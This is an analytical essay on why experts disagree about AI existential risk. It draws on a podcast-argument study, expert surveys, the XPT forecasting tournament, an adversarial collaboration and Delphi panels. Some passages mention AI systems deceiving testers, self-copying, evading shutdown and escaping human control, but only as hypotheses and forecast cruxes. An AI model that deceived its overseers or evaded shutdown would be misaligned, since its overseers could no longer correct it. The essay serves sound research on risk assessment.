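A survey can only find the beliefs that its author thought to ask about. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, instead analyzed what people said when they had hours to explain themselves. Their material was the Lex Fridman podcast, a long-form interview show that has had hundreds of guests with views on AI. They covered nearly all of the 493 episodes released between April 2018 and March 2026, using language models for almost every step:

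1. Two models each summarize what a guest said about the risks and effects of AI, leaving out the host. A third model checks the summaries against the transcript and writes a final version.
2. From this version, the models extract each conclusion the guest reached and the premises that support it. They also add premises that the guest never stated but that the argument needs.
3. They label every premise as one of five types: a claim about present or past facts, a forecast, a causal claim, a definition or a value judgment.
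4. They sort the conclusions by topic and mark each as optimistic, neutral or pessimistic.
5. They pair every optimistic conclusion on a topic with every pessimistic one by a different speaker, and ask whether one person could hold both. If not, the two conclusions disagree.
6. Within each disagreeing pair, they look for divergences, which are places where the two arguments make incompatible claims about the same thing, and label these by type as well.
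7. They ask of each divergence whether it would disappear if the speakers settled another one. If it wouldn't, it is a root divergence.

On existential risk, the guests reached 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions. These made 9,182 pairs, of which 7,526 disagreed, and the models found 12,761 root divergences in them.

One of the pairs is Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, both AI researchers. According to Severin Field, LeCun puts the chance of an AI catastrophe below 1% and Yampolskiy puts it at 99%. On the podcast, LeCun argued that AI will improve gradually, that everyone will have an AI assistant able to block attacks by other AIs, and that new technologies have always led to countermeasures. Yampolskiy argued that permanently safe superintelligence is like a perpetual motion machine, because it would take extremely complex software that never has a bug. He also argued that an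 existential disaster leaves no second chance.

Koçak and colleagues trace the two men's disagreement to three questions. The first, a forecast, is whether AI will improve slowly enough for safety measures to keep up. The second, a causal question, is whether many good AIs could make a catastrophic failure recoverable. The third, which they label factual, is whether the historical pattern of countermeasures applies to risks that allow no recovery. The two men don't disagree about values, since both consider extinction unacceptable.

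A raw count of roots would be hard to interpret, because speakers use some types of premise more than others. Koçak and colleagues therefore compare each type's share of the roots with its share of all the premises in the paired arguments. If people were equally likely to disagree about any premise, the two shares would match. (The figures for definitions are what remains after subtracting the other four types.)

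| Type of premise | Share of premises | Share of root divergences |
|---|---|---|
| Causal claims | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Present or past facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Value judgments | 16.6% | 11.1% |
| Definitions | 5.5% | 4.1% |

Facts are the most common type of premise, but they cause only half as many disagreements as their number would suggest. Forecasts cause more than twice as many as their number would suggest. The optimists and the pessimists use a similar mix of premise types, so neither side relies much more than the other on facts, speculation or values.

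Causal claims and definitions, the types that belong most directly to a background theory, make up about 44% of the roots. Forecasts are harder to classify. Someone might start from the belief that "AI will improve gradually", or might derive it from an unstated theory about how AI research works. If all the forecasts came from theories, the share would rise to about 70%.

The models also grouped arguments by the mechanism they rely on. Twelve speakers used the most common pessimistic mechanism, in which a misaligned superintelligence pursues goals that leave no place for humans. Ten optimists saw no credible near-term path to superintelligence, and others argued that AI will lack dangerous drives because it is designed rather than evolved. These arguments are close to the beliefs in Severin Field's two clusters, although the method and most of the people were different. That agreement is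 probably the best evidence in either study.

There are several reasons to be cautious about the percentages. One podcast host chose all of the guests, and many of them are well known because they hold strong views, so an ordinary AI researcher with a vague estimate of 5% is unlikely to appear. The guests were also speaking to an audience. As Koçak and colleagues point out, the reasons people give for an opinion may not be the ones that led them to it.

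The method's definition of divergence also makes factual disagreement harder to detect, because it counts only incompatible claims about the same thing. Suppose one speaker has read a dozen reports of AI systems deceiving their testers and the other has read none. If the second speaker never mentions deception, the models record no factual disagreement, even though the reports may explain the whole difference between their views. So the 19% shows that the speakers seldom contradict each other about facts, but they may still have seen different evidence.

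The labels can also be debated. Whether past countermeasures are a good guide to a risk with no second chance looks more like a theoretical question than a factual one. If the models often label such questions as factual, the table understates the share of theory.

The reliability of the models is another concern. Across all topics, 76% of conclusions rested on at least one premise that the speaker had not stated. The models added about a third of the causal premises but only about a tenth of the factual ones, so some of the causal disagreements may be between sentences that neither speaker said.

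Two doctoral students checked the extracted arguments for 30 of the summaries. In the November 2025 version, at least one student was only partly satisfied with 11 of 109 arguments, and when the students extracted arguments themselves, both found points the models had missed. In the June 2026 version, both fully accepted 196 of 200. This is a good result, but the students worked from the summaries, so they couldn't catch mistakes in the summaries themselves. The headline percentages depend on which divergences are classified as roots. For that step, Koçak and colleagues report how often the models agreed with one another, but models trained on similar text may share the same mistakes.

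Results on the other topics suggest that the models can notice conflicts over values. In the debate about AI companions, value judgments made up about a third of the divergences. Andrew Huberman, for instance, didn't dispute Eugenia Kuyda's evidence that chatbots reduce loneliness, but held that real human contact is preferable. The sample for that topic was small, and the higher share of value conflicts could be due to chance, but the result still shows that the method can find such conflicts. Koçak and colleagues also note that opponents who spent months debating AI risk in a separate project came to a similar diagnosis.

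### Researchers who had never thought about it

In the ESPAI, respondents who had thought little about smarter-than-human machines gave the same 5% median as everyone else. This seems to count against the idea that experts' answers depend on their theories. The lowest option on the scale for how much they had thought about such machines was "I can't remember thinking about this". Someone who chose it presumably had no theory about why AI systems deceive, unlike Ruth and Karl, the two researchers in the earlier example.

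Theories could still affect the estimates even though the medians match, because people can change their estimates without moving the median. For example, 100 researchers might all put the risk at 5% and then study the subject. Forty-five become convinced that AI will be an uncontrollable agent and go up to 30%, 45 decide that it will be a tool and go down to 0.5%, and ten stay at 5%. The median is still 5%, but the mean has risen to about 14% and most of the researchers are now in two groups that disagree widely.

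We would need to compare the spread of answers among respondents who had thought a lot with the spread among those who hadn't. If theories drive disagreement, the first group should be more divided. If the two groups are equally divided, much of the spread must come from something that doesn't need much thought, such as temperament or how people use numbers. The released ESPAI data would be enough to check this.

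The median or the mean also shifts somewhat. Grace and colleagues report that respondents who had thought more about AI risks gave higher probabilities to extremely bad outcomes. This agrees with Severin Field's finding that people who know the safety literature worry more.

For many of the respondents who had thought little about the question, 5% was probably just a way to write "unlikely, but I can't rule it out". They may well have background theories too, picked up from films or from years of working with software. But if every answer counts as the product of some theory, the claim that theories explain the answers can't be wrong, so it isn't very informative.

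### Familiarity, profession and motive

Severin Field favors a simpler explanation than clashing theories for at least part of the disagreement, which is that many skeptics may not know the arguments. The survey asked about instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with almost any goal would pursue certain subgoals such as self-preservation. Of the respondents, 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name, and 21% knew it fairly well or better. (The paper's abstract mistakenly says that only 21% "had heard of" it.) Similarly, 58% knew at most the name of scalable oversight, meaning ways to supervise AI systems that are more capable than people.

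Respondents who were more familiar with AI safety concepts tended to be more concerned. Of those who knew scalable oversight fairly well, 15% thought we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. But the familiar group had only about 20 to 25 people, probably including most of the seven or eight safety researchers, so this may largely be the difference between professions again. Across all respondents, the correlation between knowing instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation.

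The survey also included a small experiment in which each respondent read one of four texts, assigned at random, and then rated the nine statements again. Three of the texts, including an essay on AI by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, warned of dangers from advanced technology. The fourth was a magazine article that didn't mention existential risk. Respondents' answers hardly changed, whichever text they had read.

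If ignorance of the arguments were the main cause, reading a clear statement of them should have had some effect. Severin Field takes the result as a sign that people hold robust worldviews, which is hard to reconcile with the suggestion that skepticism comes from unfamiliarity. However, the reading took less than five minutes, and only 87 people got past it, or about 22 for each text, so only a large effect would have shown up.

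Many researchers on each side think the other side doesn't understand the subject. In the 2023 ESPAI, 55% of the 671 machine-learning researchers who were asked said that people's concerns about future AI risks are due to misunderstandings of AI research "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". Many safety researchers, in turn, think that people who aren't worried don't know much about AI safety. Both groups may be partly right. In Severin Field's survey, safety researchers were somewhat less familiar with technical machine-learning concepts.

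Based on the published averages, differences between safety researchers, academics and industry staff account for only about a fifth of the variation in answers to "risks are overstated". The rest is disagreement among people with the same kind of job. In the ESPAI, industry and academic researchers both gave a median risk of at least 5%, and seniority made little difference.

Where people took their first degree mattered more, at least for timing. Grace and colleagues found that researchers who had taken theirs in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than those who had studied elsewhere, while citations and years in the field had no significant effect. It's hard to see what evidence about AI undergraduates in one region would get that researchers who studied elsewhere would still lack many years later. Different assumptions about technology seem more likely to explain the gap, though people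 from different places may also answer survey questions differently.

People's beliefs could also influence their choice of profession, as they might for the lab staff who expect explosive growth. People who think AI will probably kill everyone have a much stronger reason to become safety researchers than people who find the idea silly. The safety researchers' greater knowledge may therefore be a result of their concern rather than its cause.

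Motive is the hardest of these explanations to test. People at AI companies gain if the public thinks AI is safe, and safety researchers' funding depends on AI being dangerous. Industry respondents in Severin Field's survey were slightly more inclined than academics to call the risks overstated (3.57 against 3.27), but there were only 14 of them, and the difference could easily be due to chance. A strong financial bias should have produced a clear gap in the ESPAI. A subtler bias might not, because people who want a conclusion can come to believe the premises that lead to it. Neither the survey nor the podcast study can be used to distinguish them from people who started with the premises and reasoned to the conclusion.

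### The researchers who didn't answer

Selection also happens when people decide whether to take a survey. In a comment on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), a reader called lilly raised the common worry that researchers unconcerned about AI risk may not have opened the survey.

Katja Grace's reply in the AI Impacts FAQ relies on the vague wording of the invitation and on how little of the survey people could see before answering. Of the 3,270 people who opened the survey, 492 (15%) left without answering anything. They could see at most three pages before they had to answer a question, and only the third mentioned extinction, so few can have left because of it. Grace admits that safety researchers were probably keener to take part, but thinks there were too few of them to matter.

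The team also looked up public information on 369 people who had responded and 589 who hadn't. People in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women 66% as common. Researchers in Asia responded at 84% of the average rate, which probably lowers the published risk, because respondents who had studied in Asia gave higher extinction estimates. These comparisons don't measure opinion directly. People of the same sex, region and job can have quite different views about AI, and those views may affect whether they respond.

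A few researchers are known to have declined to take part because of their views. In 2024 the team offered a link where people who declined could explain why. Only 12 out of tens of thousands used it, and two of the 12 wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research. An informal poll suggested that such reasons might account for about 10% of non-respondents, though Grace doubts the figure is that high.

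The headline result on extremely bad outcomes would change if the share answering below 5% were about nine percentage points higher among non-respondents than among respondents. Respondents were 15% of those invited, and 42% of them gave less than 5%. That 42% amounts to about 6% of everyone invited (0.15 × 42%). For the median of all invited researchers to fall below 5%, another 44% of those invited would have to come from the 85% who didn't respond, so about 51% of non-respondents would have to be below 5%.

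That bias is smaller than the "massive bias" Grace argues against, and the survey can't rule it out. But it would lower the median only to just under 5%, and many researchers would still give 10% or more. Non-response is a reason to distrust the exact figure, but the disagreement would remain even after correcting for it.

### How the choice of population sets the median

Bias of this sort arises by accident. Survey teams have a much bigger effect on the result when they decide whom to invite.

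In February 2026, the organizers of a summit on existential security surveyed the people who were coming, whom they described as leaders and key thinkers on existential risk and AI safety. Among the 59 who let their answers be published, the median probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. The lowest answer was 5%, the same figure the typical AI author gave in the ESPAI.

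Grace and colleagues collect results from several other groups, including the experts and superforecasters in the XPT, the 2022 forecasting tournament.

| Group and year of survey | What they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Human extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| Nuclear and biological risk experts, 2022 | Same | 2% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Same | 3% |
| General existential-risk experts, 2022 | Same | 4.75% |
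| AI authors, 2019 | "Extremely bad" long-run effect of HLMI | 2% |
| AI authors, 2023 | Same | 5% |
| AI authors, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI within 100 years | 5% |
| AI safety leaders, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause before 2100 | 25% |

The rows are not strictly comparable. The safety leaders' question didn't name AI as the cause, so it also covered nuclear war and engineered pandemics, which should make the figure higher. Its deadline was about 23 years earlier than that of the 100-year ESPAI question, which should make the figure lower. Unlike the ESPAI question, it also didn't require that disempowerment be "severe" and as bad as extinction. This last difference may matter most. One respondent put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not be bad in itself.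 Another didn't count an outcome as disempowerment if human preferences still shaped the future.

Differences in timing and sample size also make the surveys harder to compare. The leaders answered more than two years after the AI authors, and AI had progressed a great deal in between. The XPT had only 15 general existential-risk experts, and the uncertainty range around their median ran from 1.9% to 14%. Even similar samples can give different results. Authors at the same two conferences gave a median of 5% in 2016, 2% in 2019 and 5% in 2022.

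But wording and timing are unlikely to explain a fivefold difference between AI authors and safety leaders. The organizers invited people because they work on existential risk, and most people do that because they already think the risk is high. Someone who expects AI to remain a controllable tool is unlikely to make a career of preventing an AI takeover. Critics added that the survey also left out many people who are worried. One guessed that the people invited represent about 30% of thinking on existential risk and AI safety.

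Suppose a new survey invited AI authors and safety leaders in equal numbers, and everyone repeated their earlier answer. Of the authors' answers to the 100-year question, 59% were below 10%, as were fewer than a quarter of the leaders' answers. Less than half of the combined group would therefore be below 10%, so the new median would be at least 10%. It could not be above 25%, because at least half of each group gave 25% or less. The change in who was surveyed would alone make the median two to five times the ESPAI's figure.

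No group of respondents is neutral enough to settle the matter. AI authors know how the systems work, but many haven't met the main arguments about risk. Safety leaders know the arguments, but they went into the field because they found them convincing. Superforecasters have good records on questions about the next year or two, but may have no special insight into superintelligence. The median answer depends on which group is surveyed, because each holds a different mix of theories.

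Selecting people who share a broad outlook doesn't produce agreement, either. The safety leaders were fairly close together on timing. Half of them gave a year between 2031 and 2036 for an even chance of AI that can do more than 90% of jobs. Their risk estimates ran from 5% to 95%, with the middle half between 14% and 50%. People who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher risks, but the correlation was only −0.25, so timing accounted for about 6% of the variation. In memos for the summit, some attendees argued that alignment could be solvable and that developers had already fixed many worrying behaviors. Others held that today's models are misaligned in ways that would be disastrous in more capable models. Dividing experts into "tool" and "agent" groups would put nearly all of these people in one group and miss what they disagree about.

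### Measuring how much theories explain

Statisticians have a standard way to divide up a spread like this. Sort the respondents into groups according to their theory. Then

total variance = variance between the groups' averages + average variance within the groups

Suppose half of the respondents see AI as an agent and give 30% on average, while the other half see it as a tool and give 4%. The overall average is 17%, and each group is 13 points from it, so the variance between groups is 13², or 169. If the standard deviation is 20 points among the first half and 5 among the second, the average variance within groups is (400 + 25)/2, or 212.5. Theories then account for 169 out of 381.5, about 44% of the total. The rest is disagreement among people who hold the same theory. (For very small probabilities it would be better to do this with the logarithm of the odds, so that the difference between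 0.1% and 1% isn't lost.)

No published survey has all the data for this calculation. The same people would have to give a probability and say what they believe about how AI works. The belief questions must not already contain the conclusion, as "the risks are overstated" does. The survey would also need to record which evidence respondents have seen, because people who read different papers may end up with different theories. Some respondents would need to answer again a month later. If their answers change a lot, part of the variance within groups is noise and not real disagreement. The groups would also have to be narrow enough to separate two safety researchers who disagree about whether alignment is going well.

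Even a high share would only show that theories and estimates are correlated. To find out whether an estimate is theory-laden, researchers would also have to ask people what probability they would give if they accepted the opposing theory. If someone who puts the risk at 40% would put it at 2% if AI systems never developed goals of their own, that would show that the estimate depends largely on the expectation that they will, whereas an answer of 35% would show that it rests mostly on something else.

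The 2023 ESPAI data already allow a rough first estimate. About 650 respondents answered the survey's question about power-seeking by AI systems in 2043, and nearly all of them also answered one of the extinction questions. They were divided on power-seeking, which is central to the argument that AI could escape human control. Grouping them by their answer on power-seeking, separately for each version of the extinction question, would show how much of the variance in their risk estimates this one belief accounts for.

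## Experiments in which disagreeing experts exchanged arguments

Surveys record what experts think before they exchange arguments. If experts disagree mainly because they have seen different evidence, sharing it should bring their estimates closer together. The Forecasting Research Institute has tested this on AI risk twice, first in a large tournament and then with a small group that worked on the question for two months, and the estimates hardly moved either time.

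### Why sharing evidence should produce agreement

Suppose two colleagues both accept Ruth's theory from the earlier example, so that each independent report of an AI system deceiving its testers multiplies their odds of disaster by four. One has read two reports and puts the chance of disaster at 46%. The other has read one different report and puts it at 17%. Once they share what they have read, each knows of three reports and both are at 77%, which is higher than either started. Sharing evidence therefore doesn't have to bring people to a figure between their original ones, and if a group always settles on such a figure, its members may be doing something other than learning from the evidence.

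The mathematician Robert Aumann proved a stronger result, which *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* summarizes. If rational people start from identical priors, and their current probabilities and their rationality are common knowledge among them, those probabilities must be the same. They don't need to exchange their evidence, because each can learn from the other's probability. The paper adds that identical priors are a doubtful assumption in practice. Ruth and Karl both began at 5%, but their priors aren't identical. A prior in Aumann's sense also includes how likely each report would be with and without a coming disaster, and they disagree about those likelihoods.

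Experts may fail to converge for reasons other than their different theories. They may distrust the other side and give little weight to its reports and estimates. Someone known for a strong view may lose face, or funding, by giving it up. Nobody can count on collecting a reward for an accurate forecast about 2100, so participants may not try very hard. They may also misunderstand each other. We can attribute a failure to converge to different theories only if the experiment removed these other obstacles.

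### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The XPT ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* gives 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, while other accounts give 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Only some of the experts specialized in AI.

The tournament had four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone. They then worked in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, and after that in mixed teams. In the last stage, they read another team's forecasts and reasons, then updated their own forecasts one last time.

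The organizers rewarded accurate forecasts and explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. This works for questions that will be answered within a few years. For more distant questions, they rewarded participants for predicting other forecasters' answers. This gave participants a good reason to understand their opponents' views, but no reason to adopt them.

| Outcome by 2100 | Median superforecaster | Median AI expert |
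|---|---|---|
| AI causes a catastrophe (at least 10% of humanity dies within five years) | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI causes human extinction | 0.38% | 3% |

Dividing the second row by the first gives the rough chance that a catastrophe would go as far as extinction, which is 18% for the superforecasters and 25% for the AI experts. These are close, so the two groups seem to disagree mostly about whether AI will kill people on that scale at all. (The medians in a column may come from different people, so this is only an approximation.)

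The tournament's first report, *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger et al., 2023), described "minimal convergence of beliefs". *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg et al., 2025) likewise concludes that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. The groups' forecasts for the near future were often much closer. The superforecasters expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and the experts expected it in 2030, but both dates were too late.

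Some readers thought the tournament was too shallow a test. The blogger Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI and extinction, and that a couple of months spent discussing them alongside a dozen other questions wasn't enough to absorb them. Damien Laird wrote that people commented less over the months. Peter McCluskey, who took part, noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. If they were right, the lack of convergence might have had little to do with differences between the participants' theories.

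### Two months of adversarial collaboration

The institute ran a smaller and more intensive follow-up in April and May 2023, before Alexander and McCluskey published their criticisms that July. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to state each other's views fairly and to agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reported the full results, and the journal *Risk Analysis* published an article on the project in 2025.

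The organizers recruited 11 skeptics and 11 concerned participants. The skeptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts who had put the chance of AI extinction below 1% in the XPT and had explained their forecasts well. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, recommended many of them.

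Participants earned an hourly rate for up to ten hours a week. The median skeptic spent 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. The participants argued on an online forum, and every two weeks each had a call with a member of the other group, in which both had to summarize the other's view. The skeptics also read a series of essays on AI risk by Holden Karnofsky, and most attended question-and-answer sessions with three outside experts.

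The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either human extinction or a collapse that, for at least a million years, kept the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year.

| Group | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |
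| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |

The skeptics' median estimate rose while their mean fell, so it is hard to say that they moved toward the other side. Five raised their estimates and four lowered them, not counting one who was correcting a typing error.

Six members of the concerned group did lower their estimates, and none raised theirs. But three of the six said this was because governments and the public were starting to take AI risk seriously, in the weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. Only one cited a reason closer to an argument about the risk itself, namely a better understanding of how often other species had died out after humans arrived. The project had no comparison group of similar people who followed the news but didn't debate, so we can't tell how much of the five-point drop would have happened without the debate.

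Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the result. At the end, the organizers asked everyone for the best arguments on both sides, and the lists matched well. The skeptics could explain why AI systems with almost any goal might seek resources and resist shutdown. The concerned participants could explain that extinction requires many separate things to go wrong and that killing everyone is very hard. Listing an argument requires fairly little understanding, as Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge, and a deeper understanding might take longer. Still, the skeptics had much more exposure to the other side's case than they would have in the XPT, and it made almost no difference to them.

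The project dealt less well with reputation and distrust. The organizers chose the concerned participants partly for their ability to present their side clearly, and people in that role may find it awkward to concede. Most participants were satisfied with the other group, but three of the 11 concerned participants and one skeptic were not.

Small movements like these are common in adversarial collaborations. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had taken part in them, found that about 34% reported some change of belief, 24% reported none and 41% said it was complicated. Many of those scholars had run a study together and could look at the results, whereas the AI forecasters could only agree on what to look for in the future.

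### The search for a crux

Participants and organizers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, nearly all of them events that might happen by 2030. Participants spent about ten minutes each on 33 of these and about an hour each on four. For every event, they estimated how likely it was and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if it happened. The organizers then worked out what each person's estimate of the chance of catastrophe would have to be if the event didn't happen.

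The table gives the median estimate of existential catastrophe by 2100 in both cases.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned, if it happens / if not | Skeptics, if it happens / if not |
|---|---|---|
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their own risk estimates | 6% / 32% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| The median XPT superforecaster gives AI extinction at least 5% | 28% / 17% | 1% / 0.02% |
| Experts chosen by the concerned side accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 2% / 24% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
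| Evaluators conclude that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% / 23% | 1% / 0.1% |
| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year from 2023 | 25% / 25% | 0.1% / 0.1% |

The best crux for bringing the groups together was about METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar evaluator. It was the most promising crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of one skeptic and one concerned participant, but it wouldn't narrow the gap by much. In the typical pair, a skeptic with the alias Blake put the probability of existential catastrophe at 0.2% and a concerned participant with the alias Yael put it at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 percentage points.

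- If evaluators do find these abilities, Yael goes up to 30.5% and Blake to 0.22%. The gap grows to about 30 points.
- If they don't, Yael comes down to 19.4% and Blake stays at about 0.2%. The gap shrinks to about 19 points.

Yael gave the finding a 31.5% chance and Blake gave it 15%, which the organizers combined into 22%. Weighting the two gaps by this probability gives an expected gap of about 21.7 points, so the best crux in the project would remove about one point of disagreement. Rosenberg and colleagues report a reduction of 5.35%, or 1.2 points, because they measured disagreement on a logarithmic scale.

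Even that small reduction happens only because Yael and Blake disagree about how likely the finding is. A consistent person can't expect to change their mind in a known direction. Weighting Yael's two possible future estimates by Yael's own 31.5% chance of the finding gives the original 22.9%. So if Blake had also given the finding 31.5%, the expected gap would have stayed at about 22.7 points.

An ideal crux is therefore an event that both people would find decisive but only one of them expects. Rosenberg and colleagues imagine two people who put the probability of extinction at 1% and 40%. Both would raise their estimate to 90% if AI caused explosive economic growth by 2030, and both would drop below 1% if it didn't. They disagree only about whether the growth will happen, so their disagreement would end in 2030. People with different background theories, like Ruth and Karl, also disagree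 about what the event would mean, so they may have no such crux.

The concerned participants disagreed about what the finding on dangerous abilities would mean. One thought it would make catastrophe more likely because it would mean that powerful AI was close. Another would have been reassured that evaluators could catch the behavior in time. This is probably why the group's median estimate is nearly the same whether or not evaluators make the finding.

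Low starting estimates also limit how much any crux can be expected to change someone's mind. Someone whose estimate is 0.1% can think there is at most a 10% chance of learning something that would raise it to 1%, because a 10% chance of a 1% estimate already accounts for the full 0.1%. The project may also have missed better questions, and its questions didn't cover what people would think if several surprising things happened together.

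Of the possible events by 2030, each group would learn most from a change of mind among its own kind of expert. The concerned participants would become much less worried if leading alignment researchers did, but seven of the nine skeptics who answered that question wouldn't change their estimates at all. The skeptics might reasonably say that they reject the theory those researchers rely on. But if people trust experts partly for holding the theory they think is right, an exchange of views between the two groups can't have much effect.

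### How much of the disagreement is about timing

The groups agreed much more closely on questions about other harms and longer periods, which a participant had suggested. The broadest question covered AI causing extinction, a 50% fall in the human population, or average human well-being below 4 on a ten-point scale.

| Outcome | Concerned | Skeptics | Ratio | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
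| Existential catastrophe by 2100 (final estimates) | 20% | 0.12% | 167 | 20 |
| More than 60% of people die within five years, by 2100 | 32% | 1% | 32 | 31 |
| Any of the severe harms by 2100 | 35% | 7.6% | 4.6 | 27 |
| Any of the severe harms by 3023 | 40% | 30% | 1.3 | 10 |

Much of the disagreement is about when an AI disaster would happen, but much of it is also about whether humanity could survive one. The skeptics spread the risk over many centuries, with a median of 12% for the years from 2100 to 2200 and 20% for the rest of the millennium, while the concerned group gave those periods only 3% and 1%. The table changes both the kinds of harm counted and the time horizon. Most of the convergence in ratios comes from counting more kinds of harm before 2100, and the longer horizon adds only the last step, though it is the only change that narrows the gap in percentage points.

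The figures for the year 3023 are also the least reliable in the project. Nobody has a track record of forecasting a thousand years ahead, and an answer of 30% or 40% may mean little more than "quite possible". The skeptics' medians for the three separate periods add up to almost 40%, although their overall median is 30%. Medians don't have to add up, but a ten-point difference between the groups doesn't mean much when one group's total changes by almost that much depending on how it is calculated.

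The two groups disagreed less about when powerful AI will exist than about when it will replace humans as the main force determining the future. Both put the chance that AI will outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100 at around 90%. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force by 2045, and the median skeptic said 2450. Skeptics expected that many important tasks would still need people, that machines would be slow to master physical work, and that society might choose not to deploy powerful AI widely. They gave that last possibility a 20% chance, compared with 4% in the concerned group.

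Rosenberg and colleagues name four main disagreements: how soon AI will be far more capable than people in every relevant area, how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society will respond. They see a more general difference in outlook behind these. The skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned participants from what happened to large mammals when a more intelligent species arrived. The concerned group also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while the skeptics wanted to see dangerous behavior in real systems.

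This is good evidence that background theories matter, since the participants had two months to remove simpler causes of disagreement. It is weaker evidence about experts in general. The organizers picked these 22 people because they disagreed strongly and could defend their views, so they are probably harder to persuade than an AI researcher who answered 5% in a survey.

### What feedback rounds can fix

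Most expert panels are less combative. In the best-known procedure, the Delphi method, experts answer privately, read a summary of everyone's answers and reasons without names attached, and answer again, often several times. The private first round keeps early answers independent. Anonymity makes it harder for a famous or forceful member to dominate and lets people change their minds without embarrassment.

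The IDEA protocol, a related method, adds open discussion. Its name stands for its four steps.

| Step | What happens | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Investigate | Experts study the question alone and give a private first estimate, usually with a range | Getting independent answers |
| Discuss | They see everyone's estimates and talk through the reasons, with a facilitator | Sharing evidence and finding out who has read the question differently |
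| Estimate | They give a second private estimate | Letting people revise, or refuse to, without an audience |
| Aggregate | The organizers combine the second estimates by a formula | Producing one figure without forcing agreement |

These steps work well against two of the causes of disagreement described earlier. If one expert takes "disempowerment" to include a peaceful handover to machines and another doesn't, discussion should reveal the difference. If one has missed an important paper, someone can mention it. But Ruth and Karl could follow the protocol perfectly and still give 17% and 5% again. The last step would then average these to 11%, which follows from neither theory. The useful result would be the record of why they differ, which a panel leaves out if it publishes only the 11%.

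*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is a large MIT study that used the Delphi method. It surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of them completed all three. The experts assessed up to 24 kinds of risk, from loss of privacy to misaligned AI. For each one, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years. In the second and third rounds, they saw the anonymous comments and charts of everyone's answers, and could revise their own.

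The first finding in MIT's public summary, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, is that 18 of the 24 risks have at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if nobody takes extra precautions. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities. "Catastrophic" here could mean a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable damage to something like democracy, so these numbers can't be compared with the XPT's, which were for events that kill about 800 million people or more. The numbers are also averages, and Saeri and colleagues report that the experts disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe, especially for risks with no historical record, such as misalignment and dangerous capabilities. They write that the Delphi method "exposes rather than resolves" these disagreements.

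We would expect this if the experts were using different theories, although the design may have hidden some of the disagreement. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about. A researcher who thinks misalignment is a confused idea is less likely to claim expertise in it, so the panel for that risk may lean toward people who take it seriously. The survey also pre-filled each person's earlier answers, which saved time but made it easiest to leave them unchanged.

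The study also shows that extra rounds can't fix a badly designed question. One of the 24 risks was harm to AI systems themselves, but the scale of harms covered only people and institutions. Some experts said their ratings reflected confusion about the question, and the team left the results for this risk out of its main figures.

Saeri and colleagues suggest adversarial collaboration as a possible way to resolve disagreements that their own method could not. The 2023 project is a reason not to expect too much from it, but the project's questions about cruxes and longer time periods revealed much more about why people disagreed than another round of ratings would have.

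### When agreement is only conformity

A panel's estimates can converge without the experts learning anything about the risk. Suppose five experts put a risk at 1%, 2%, 5%, 20% and 40%. They see one another's numbers and, uncomfortable about standing out, each move halfway to the median. Their new answers are 3%, 3.5%, 5%, 12.5% and 22.5%. The spread has halved, and a report could describe this as growing consensus, although nobody has offered a fact or an argument.

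Moving toward other people's estimates can be reasonable. If Karl thinks Ruth is as good a judge as he is, her 17% gives him some reason to doubt his theory. But once people have adjusted to one another, their answers are no longer independent, and anyone who counts five similar estimates as five separate pieces of evidence will be too confident. Researchers therefore need to publish both the first and final estimates.

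An experiment could separate learning from conformity. After the first round, the organizers would show a random third of the panel only the other experts' numbers, another third only their reasons, and the rest neither. If seeing the numbers made experts' answers converge as much as seeing the reasons did, the arguments would account for little of the convergence. Asking everyone again privately a few months later would show whether the changes lasted.

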